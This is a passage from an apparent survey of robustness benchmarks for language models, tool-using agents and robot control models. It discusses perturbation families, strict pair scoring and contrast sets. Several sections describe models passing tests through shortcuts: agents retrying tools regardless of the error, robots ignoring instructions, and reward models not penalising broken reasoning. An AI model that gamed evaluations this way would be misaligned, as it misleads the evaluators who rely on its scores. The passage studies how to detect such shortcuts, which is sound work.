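For agents, Zhou and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how much different families of perturbations have in common. Using a method they call ToolRL-DR, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 3,900 examples covering three of their four families: altered text, extra tools, and misleading descriptions of cost or speed. None of the examples contained the fourth, an error message in reply to a tool call. They compared the resulting model with a published one that had the same training on clean examples.

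The model trained on clean examples lost 31.5 points when its first tool call returned an error. The model trained on perturbed examples lost 23.1, so training on other faults reduced the loss by about 27%. The two models scored about the same on clean tasks, at 63.8 and 64.3.

But the model both started from lost only 23.7 points before this tool training. Training on clean examples had made the model more fragile to tool errors, and training on perturbed examples mostly avoided that harm. The success rate under tool errors was 37.1% before training, 32.3% after clean training and 41.2% after perturbed training, so perturbed training improved on the starting model by four points and on the clean-trained one by nine.

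Failed runs fell from 808 to 702. Runs in which the model wrote an apology or an explanation and made no second tool call fell from 380 to about 240, while wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model had become more persistent about retrying. But a model that always called some tool, whatever the error message, would produce the same pattern and earn credit under the benchmark's scoring. The experiment is therefore better evidence that several families share one weakness, giving up too early, than that training on a few families makes an agent robust in general.

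Zhou and colleagues measured the overlap more cleanly in a second experiment, where they trained on the first two groups only and tested on misleading descriptions of cost and speed. Success rose from 18.8% to 23.0%. It reached 30.3% when the training set, kept at the same size, also included misleading descriptions. Training on other families therefore gave a little over a third of the gain from training that included the tested family.

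### Are families interchangeable?

If all perturbations exposed the same weakness, a benchmark builder could run only the family that takes the least work. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) come close to this position in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They tested nine downloadable models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. They ran each question under 24 conditions, which combined two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, three settings for added noise (such as tabs in place of spaces) and two levels of randomness in the model's output.

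They then measured how much each of the four factors affected whether an answer was correct. About 70% of the statistical tests showed no significant effect, and the largest effect accounted for only 0.5% of the variance. They conclude that perturbations "act as arbitrary noise", so the type matters little. They also found that models answered consistently on the datasets where they were accurate, with accuracy explaining 92.4% of the variation in consistency. They therefore argue that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness separately.

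An effect of 0.5% of the variance in correctness is larger than it sounds, because most of that variance comes from some questions being harder than others. The models' average accuracy on the dataset where this effect occurred was about 73%, so the variance of a single result is 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.197, and the square root of 0.5% of that is 0.031. The different settings therefore typically moved accuracy about three points from its mean, which is as large as many of the drops that robustness benchmarks report.

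An average over models can also hide opposite weaknesses. In Romanou and colleagues' results, padding harmed Llama 3.1 8B far more than changes to words did, while the reverse was true for Claude Opus 4.5. A benchmark with only one of those kinds of perturbation would distort the comparison between the two models. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues limit their conclusion to light changes that preserve meaning, and note that it may not extend to commercial models or to agents that use tools.

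The perturbation families differ most clearly in tests of agents. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, the newest of which were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. They reran both sets with tool faults, with changed data formats and parameter names, and with casual rewordings of the request. For each family, they divided the perturbed score by the clean score and capped the result at 1.

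Most models scored close to 1 on tool faults and changed formats, but scores varied much more between models on rewording. On τ-bench, rewording lowered most leading models' scores only slightly, but on GAIA the same style of rewording caused pronounced drops for several. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline task allows only a few valid sequences of actions, so a slight misreading does little harm, whereas in an open web search a similar misreading can send the agent in the wrong direction from the start.

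The good results on tool faults depend on how gentle the test was. The testing software disturbed 20% of tool calls, but according to the published procedure it tried up to three times to recover, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, before returning an error. All three attempts fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so only about 2% of all calls gave the agent an error. The high scores therefore show only that leading agents cope with rare faults. Zhou and colleagues' agents met an error in every run and did much worse, but their models were also much smaller.

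The rewordings also varied in difficulty. One GAIA-style question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A casual version begins "hey so the eiffel tower is in france right?" and then asks about Paris, which gives away two steps of the reasoning, while another version leaves both steps to the model. Rabanser and colleagues defined four strengths of rewording, from swapped synonyms to messages with typos and missing words, but their main results use only the last of these. A result for "rewording" can therefore depend on which strength the benchmark's builder chose.

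Light changes to the presentation of a short question may well be nearly interchangeable on average, but changes that reach an agent by different routes are not. Xu and colleagues likewise found that the effects of a perturbation clustered by where it entered. A builder with a limited budget should therefore cover the different routes before adding another kind of typo. For the office agent, these routes are the request, the shared documents, the tool descriptions and the tools' replies.

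Builders can also check for overlap. Suppose typos make a model fail ten of 100 items, and rewordings also make it fail ten. If the two sets of failures were unrelated, about one item would be in both. If nine items are in both, the rewordings have added almost nothing for that model. Some overlap is inevitable because models tend to fail hard items under any change, so the comparison is most informative among items of similar difficulty.

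### What happens when one failure counts against the whole item

Some benchmarks give credit for an item only if the model succeeds on every version of it, so adding versions can lower the score even when the model stays the same. If a model has a 5% chance of failing each version, independently, it has about a 40% chance of failing at least one of ten (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A benchmark builder could therefore make any imperfect model look fragile by adding enough versions.

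Errors on versions of the same question are usually correlated, so the real effect is smaller. The models that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested on a set of film reviews were about 97% accurate. If the errors had been independent, the models would have got all 24 versions right for only 48% of the reviews. They actually gave the same answer to all 24 versions for 81% to 94% of the reviews, although this includes reviews that they got wrong every time.

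People are subject to the same effect, as Jia and Liang found when they tested readers on their distracting sentences. AddSent keeps the most damaging of up to five added sentences, whereas a variant called AddOneSent picks one at random. The table gives F1 scores:

| | Unaltered paragraph | One sentence at random (AddOneSent) | Worst of up to five (AddSent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |
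| Sixteen models, average | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |

People lost 13.1 points on AddSent but only 3.4 on AddOneSent. Jia and Liang explain that if five groups of readers saw the same unaltered paragraph, at least one group would probably make a mistake. Most of the human loss on AddSent therefore came from taking the worst of several attempts. Their conclusion about the models still holds, because the models lost about 25 points more than people on either test. But a reader who saw only the AddSent figures would greatly overestimate how often the added sentences confuse people.

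*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 current models on questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when a question counted only if the model was right across repeated tries and close variants. The stricter score matters to people who rely on such a model every day.

Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, and all four raters were right on 86 of 136, or 63%. These figures can't be compared directly with the models' results. Four different people each answered once, whereas the models had to repeat their own success, so the 63% doesn't show that the models are more consistent than people. The 90.8% is also slightly inflated, because the builders dropped every question that fewer than three of the four raters solved. Accuracy on all 315 candidate questions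 was 80.3%.

Builders can keep the strict score, which credits an item only if the model gets every version right, and avoid most of the risk of blaming perturbations for errors that would have occurred anyway. To do this, they need to fix the number of versions, report the average score as well, and run the unchanged item the same number of times under the same rule. Suppose a model is right on all ten reruns for 80% of the clean items, and on all ten variants for 65%. Of the 35 points lost, the perturbations account for 15, and the other 20 would have been lost without them.

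### What more variety costs

The strongest remedy is to hold back whole families of perturbations. The builder of the office benchmark might publish the typos, distractions and timeouts, and keep the outdated documents secret for testing. A developer who trains on the published families then can't pass the hidden one by learning its pattern. Given Mintun and colleagues' results, the hidden family must differ from the published ones in its effects as well as its name, so a new kind of misspelling would not be enough.

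Outsiders can't inspect hidden items for changes of meaning, though an independent auditor could check them under a confidentiality agreement. Hidden families also become less useful over time, because developers learn a little about what a family contains each time they submit a model and see its score. A builder who retires a family may struggle to find another that matters in practice.

Generating new items for each round is easier. Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks with adjustable settings, so that a tester can rename data fields, reorder replies or change how often tools fail. New items stop a model from passing by memorisation, but a rule learned from the old batch will still work if the generator follows the same pattern. The builder also has to check every new batch for invalid items. Scores from different batches will differ by chance, so to compare two models fairly,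 testers have to run both on the same batch, even if one already has a published score from an earlier batch.

Removing near-duplicate perturbations makes better use of a benchmark's model runs. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) add a sentence before a question and measure how much the model's answers change. The sentence must be on topic, be irrelevant to the answer and do more than restate the question. For example, they add "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend" before a problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They also check that the accepted sentences are not near-copies of one another.

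On a set of arithmetic problems, stability under these added sentences separated right answers from wrong ones better than stability under paraphrases. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher stability score 92% of the time with added sentences and 84% with paraphrases. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the difference to language models changing the meaning when they paraphrase. Their method needs 30 answers to each original question and 30 to its perturbed versions, so a benchmark of 1,000 questions would require 60,000 answers per model. The added sentences vary in content but always go at the front, so a model could pass by ignoring whatever comes first.

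A program that removes near-duplicates is also limited by its measure of similarity. Mintun and colleagues' measure missed the resemblance between two kinds of noise. Text embeddings have the reverse problem of rating phrases with opposite meanings as similar, so a filter based on them might delete one of "everyone except Dana" and "everyone including Dana" as a duplicate, although the pair would make a good sensitivity test.

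At some point more variety conflicts with realism. Mintun and colleagues chose new corruptions that differed from those in ImageNet-C but left the picture recognisable to people. They include sparkles and checkerboards, which few cameras produce. The set is a good test of whether a classifier has become too specialised in ImageNet-C, but a carmaker would learn more from glare and dirty lenses. A benchmark builder who wants both variety and realism can report the unusual families of corruptions separately and leave them out of the average meant to predict performance in use.

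Variety can also change an item's meaning, even when each part is harmless by itself. Suppose a user writes, "Dana already has the March budget. Email it to everyone else on the finance list, and don't copy her in." A program that inserts distractions in random places might put "Priya sent the April budget to the sales list" between the two sentences. "It" could now mean the April budget, and "her" could mean Priya. An agent that then emails the April budget to Dana has read the request as many people would.

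## Models that pass by ignoring the instruction

Adding more families of perturbations doesn't help detect a model that ignores the instruction if all of them leave the correct response unchanged. Suppose the office agent never reads its instructions. In its training tasks, the person to leave out was always on holiday, so it learned to send the latest budget to everyone on the finance list who isn't on holiday. Dana is on holiday, so the agent gets "Email the March budget to everyone on the finance list except Dana" right. It does the same thing whatever the text says, so it still gets the task right when the instruction is reworded or has typos or distractions added. Its drop and flip rate are zero, and a benchmark made only of invariance tests would rate it as perfectly robust.

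Some robots behave much like this agent.

### LIBERO-PRO

A vision-language-action model controls a robot's movements based on camera images and a written instruction. Developers usually test such models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting groceries in a basket. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from tiny differences in where the objects start. A model can therefore score well by recognising the scene and repeating the movement it learned there.

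They used the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" to demonstrate the problem. When they replaced it with "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx", the robot made nearly the same movement. When they removed the salad dressing, the robot grasped at the air where the bottle usually stood. When they put alphabet soup in its place, the robot picked up the soup. These demonstrations cover one task and don't include success rates, but no reading of the instruction would justify grasping at the empty spot.

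The benchmark itself makes five kinds of change:

| What changes | How | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | New colour, texture or size | Same task |
| Positions | Objects start in other physically possible places | Same task, different movement |
| Instruction | Paraphrase | Same task |
| Task | Different target object or action | Different task |
| Surroundings | New background or lighting | Same task |

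Every changed task must make sense and be physically possible, and each change must stay within a set distance of the original. Builders can freely combine all kinds of change except task changes, which might make a combination impossible. Zhou and colleagues also require each change to differ enough from the original to affect behaviour meaningfully. That requirement is hard to reconcile with paraphrases, which should not affect behaviour.

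The reported success rates of OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, with 50 runs per task, were above 90% on standard LIBERO and close to zero when objects moved or the task changed. The main exception was π0.5, which succeeded in 38% of runs on one group of tasks when objects were in new positions, while the other two models scored zero. In a separate test, OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once the object had moved more than 0.2 units, and π0.5 did so once it had moved about 0.4.

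Scores were often steadier when only the wording or the objects' appearance changed. Zhou and colleagues call this robustness illusory and attribute it to overfitting. Their demonstrations support that judgement, but the scores alone do not prove it, because a robot that fails a changed task may have either ignored the new instruction or understood it but been unable to carry out the movement. To distinguish the two, a tester has to record which object the robot reaches for.

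### Which object the robot reaches for

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. Rewording the instruction lowered scores by 25.3 points on average, the second-smallest drop, while moving the camera cut π0's score from 94.2 to 15.8. They then changed the requested object, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to keep handling the original object.

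Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, scored each run twice, once for the requested task and once for the task the model had learned in that scene. With new instructions, π0.5 completed the requested task in 13.2% of runs and the learned task in 60.9%. When the researchers removed the learned task's target object from one set of scenes, average success across three models rose from 20% to 40%, so the presence of a familiar object caused some of the failures.

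They also ran the original tasks with no instruction. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, completed 98.2% of the tasks in LIBERO's Object group, compared with 98.4% with the instruction. In the Goal group, where ten tasks share one scene, OpenVLA-OFT completed 10.0% and π0.5 completed 10.2%, about what guessing would achieve. With the instruction, both completed about 98%. The same models therefore do use language when the scene doesn't reveal the task.

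That result suggests that a better test would include several tasks per scene. If a scene allows k different tasks, a model that ignores language can succeed on at most 1/k of them. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) applies this idea by adding 59 new tasks to existing LIBERO scenes. π0.5 scored 93.8% on the original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones. When the instruction named a new place to put the object, the model failed all 260 runs.

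Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, measure how much a set of scenes leaves for the instruction to decide. If scene s appears with K_s training tasks, out of K tasks in total with equal numbers of examples, then

scene entropy = Σ (K_s / K) × log₂ K_s.

The result is 0 bits when every scene has only one task. LIBERO's four main groups of tasks score 0.880 bits, of which the Goal group contributes (10/40) × log₂ 10 = 0.83. RoboFollow scores 3.782 bits. *InstructMove* (2026) likewise uses crowded scenes in which a robot can't identify the target by sight alone.

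A builder can also expose the weakness by training a model without instructions. *LangForce* (2026) reports that such a model succeeded on 44.6% of runs over 24 tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with instructions. A benchmark with a gap that small is a poor test of whether a robot follows instructions.

### Whether newer robots still do it

Recent models still show the problem. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked four models for a different object in a familiar scene. The object was always visible and within reach, and in the simulated tests it had appeared in training. FastWAM and LingBot-VA are world-action models, which also learn to predict how a scene will change.

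| Model | Went for the requested object | Went for the original object |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5, physical robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7, physical robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

Clumsiness can't explain these results. In simulation, the robots completed the task with the wrong object in 69.5% to 95.0% of runs.

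The text still has some effect. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence lowered π0.5's success on the original Object tasks from 98.2% to 64.9%. Jiang and colleagues could also identify the requested object from the models' internal activity with high accuracy, so the models encoded the new request even though it rarely determined what they did.

A high score on reworded instructions doesn't show whether a model uses the instruction at all. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 91.2% success on LIBERO-Plus's reworded instructions, the highest among the models it compares. That model may follow instructions well, but a robot that recognised each scene and ignored the text could get the same score.

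Some evidence suggests that broader training helps. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer model from the company Physical Intelligence, trained on more varied data with more detailed prompts. Its training data showed robots putting rubbish in a bin and dishes in a tub, and the researchers asked it to put the rubbish in the tub and the dishes in the bin. They also asked it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, though the data showed only the opposite. The model did much better than its predecessors on both tasks, but on the second it needed generated pictures of the intended result. These are the company's own tests of only two tasks, but they show that the failure is not built into this kind of model.

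Training on scenes with several possible tasks also makes models use the instruction, though not always its full meaning. Guo and colleagues trained π0.5 on their own scenes and scored whether it attempted the right thing separately from whether it succeeded. Removing the instruction lowered its average score from 55.7% to 12.3%, so the model was using it. But on tasks about spatial relations, such as picking up the object to the left of another, its score fell from 99.1% to 45.5% when the objects swapped places. The model seems to have partly learned which movement went with which instruction.

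### Pairs with different answers

The remedy is to pair each meaning-preserving change with a small change that alters the correct response. For the office agent, the builder rewords the instruction with "apart from Dana" and alters it with "including Dana", adding a new gold answer in which Dana also receives the budget. Suppose the benchmark has 100 such instructions, each in three versions. One agent ignores the instruction and always leaves out the same person, and its only other failures occur when it can't find the file. Another agent reads the instruction but makes occasional mistakes.

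| Items correct out of 100 | Ignores the instruction | Reads the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Original ("except Dana") | 95 | 90 |
| Reworded ("apart from Dana") | 95 | 86 |
| Altered ("including Dana") | 0 | 85 |
| Original and reworded both correct | 95 | 83 |
| Original and altered both correct | 0 | 80 |

On invariance tests alone, the agent that ignores the instruction wins, 95% to 86%, and its score doesn't drop when the instruction is reworded. It scores zero on pairs with different answers, because one response can't match two conflicting gold answers. Averaging its scores on all three versions would give 63%, which would make it look like a mediocre agent instead of one that ignores the instruction. The row for original and reworded pairs controls for the extra difficulty of getting two items right.

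The pair score also detects agents that only sometimes ignore the instruction. If an agent reads the instruction 30% of the time, otherwise leaves Dana out, and makes no other mistakes, it scores 100% on the first two versions and 30% on the pairs.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to ten language datasets. A contrast set is a group of close variants of a test item, usually with different gold answers. One item shows two chow dogs face to face and asks whether a sentence describing them is true. Changing "two" to "three" in the sentence, or "chow dogs" to "cats", makes it false. Because the edits are small, superficial cues in the original usually survive, and a model that relies on them gets the variant wrong. A model is consistent on a contrast set only if it gets every member right.

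Experts wrote the variants by hand. They didn't select the ones that fooled a particular model, because that would have tailored the test to that model's weaknesses. Writing around 1,000 items took about a week of one person's work. Models scored up to 25% lower on the variants than on the original tests. Gardner and colleagues caution that, as with other perturbation tests, passing doesn't confirm that a model has the ability being tested.

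A pair score is easier to interpret beside ordinary accuracy. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, work out which pair scores are possible. With n pairs and a correct answers among the 2n items, the number of fully correct pairs c satisfies

max(0, a − n) ≤ c ≤ a/2.

With 100 pairs and 100 correct answers, c can be anything from 0 to 50. Scattering the correct answers at random would give about 25.

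Johnson and Marasović therefore calculate how often a random arrangement of the same number of correct answers would produce no more complete pairs than the model did. They call this relative consistency. Two of Gardner and colleagues' results show why it is useful:

| Task | Accuracy | Pairs fully correct | Relative consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing English grammar | 55.3% | 17.3% | About 0% |
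| Reading comprehension (ROPES) | 40.1% | 17.6% | 97.8% |

The pair scores are almost the same, but the grammar program completed far fewer pairs than its accuracy would predict. One of its pairs changes "They demanded talks with local US commanders" to "They demanded talks with great urgency", where the last phrase describes the demanding instead of the talks. Analysing both sentences in a pair the same way would produce this shortfall, although the scores don't prove that the program did so. The prediction also assumes that all items are equally hard, which is rarely true.

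### Negation and broken reasoning

FLUKE, which makes small changes to test items from six language tasks, includes both kinds of edit. On its classification tasks, four annotators chose the answer for each changed item without seeing the original answer. Otmakhova and colleagues then updated the gold answer where necessary and discarded unclear items. Their measure is the flip rate, averaged here over all the models they tested on each task:

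| Task | All changes | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 2.9% | 12.8% |
| Following precise writing instructions | 10.5% | 23.2% |
| Deciding whom a pronoun refers to | 11.1% | 24.4% |
| Finding names in a text | 8.4% | 7.4% |

Negation hurt performance no more than other changes when the task was finding names, presumably because negating a sentence doesn't change which words are names. It hurt performance far more in mathematics and writing, where it often changed what the model should produce. GPT-5's flip rate for negation was 7.0% in mathematics and 23.0% on the writing instructions.

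Increasing model size helped more with spelling mistakes than with negation. In mathematics, going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters cut Llama 3.1's flip rate from 10% to 2% for spelling mistakes, but only from 22% to 18% for negation.

Otmakhova and colleagues attribute the mathematics failures to memorisation, saying that models overlook the changed premise. That is plausible, but a flip rate can't distinguish a model that solved the old problem from one that tried the new problem and made a mistake. Some forms of negation also leave the answer unchanged, so the negation figures mix tests where the answer should change with tests where it should stay the same. Counting how often a wrong answer matches the old gold answer, as Fang and colleagues did with robots, would give a clearer result.

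Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, kept the two kinds apart when they tested process reward models. These models score each step of a written solution, and developers use the scores to train other models to reason. Let R be the overall score of a solution. For each edit, the researchers measured

ΔR = R(edited solution) − R(original solution).

Rewording a solution or changing its length should leave ΔR near zero. Inserting a false assumption or attaching the solution to an unrelated question should make ΔR strongly negative.

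Both models passed the first part, with scores changing by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. They failed the second part in different ways. When the wrong question was attached, Skywork's model typically lowered its score by about 0.8, while Qwen's score hardly changed. When false assumptions were added, Qwen's model cut some scores by the full 1.0 but left many others almost unchanged, and Skywork's model penalized them less overall. Testing only rewording would have rated the two models almost equally good and missed these failures.

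A ΔR near zero indicates a failure only if the original score was high, because a score that is already near zero can't fall much further. The test solutions come from a dataset that marks where reasoning goes wrong, so some may have had low original scores. Publishing the original and perturbed scores would show how many did.

### Changing the gold answer with the instruction

Replacing "except Dana" with "including Dana" is valid if the builder also updates the gold answer, even though it changes the meaning. The second principle requires perturbations to preserve meaning to prevent false alarms, and an agent that still leaves Dana out after this change has made a real mistake.

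The builder must then report the two kinds of test separately, because unchanged behaviour is right in one and wrong in the other. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, does this with 4,473 variants of 100 school mathematics problems. Variants in six families must keep the original numbers and answer. A seventh family makes the problem unanswerable, so the correct response is to refuse or point out the difficulty. This family has its own scoring scale and its own validity check, which confirms that the question has no answer. All four models did badly on problems with an impossible premise, usually calculating an answer anyway, though they reliably noticed when essential information was missing.

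Altered items need more checking than reworded ones because the builder must supply a correct new gold answer. The printed formula for a task change in *LIBERO-PRO* replaces the rule for success but keeps the old instruction. This is probably a slip in the notation, but a benchmark built that way would mark a robot wrong for obeying its instruction. Hou and Zhao used a simulator to check that, in each of their new tasks, the robot could grasp the object and reach the destination, and the software could detect success. For the office agent, the builder has to confirm that Dana is on the finance list and that no company rule bars her from seeing the budget.

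The altered versions must also vary. If they all contain the word "including", an agent can learn to detect that word while ignoring the rest of the instruction, much as reading-comprehension models learned to discount the last sentence of a passage. Some versions should use "except Omar", others should use "only Dana", and others should request the April budget.
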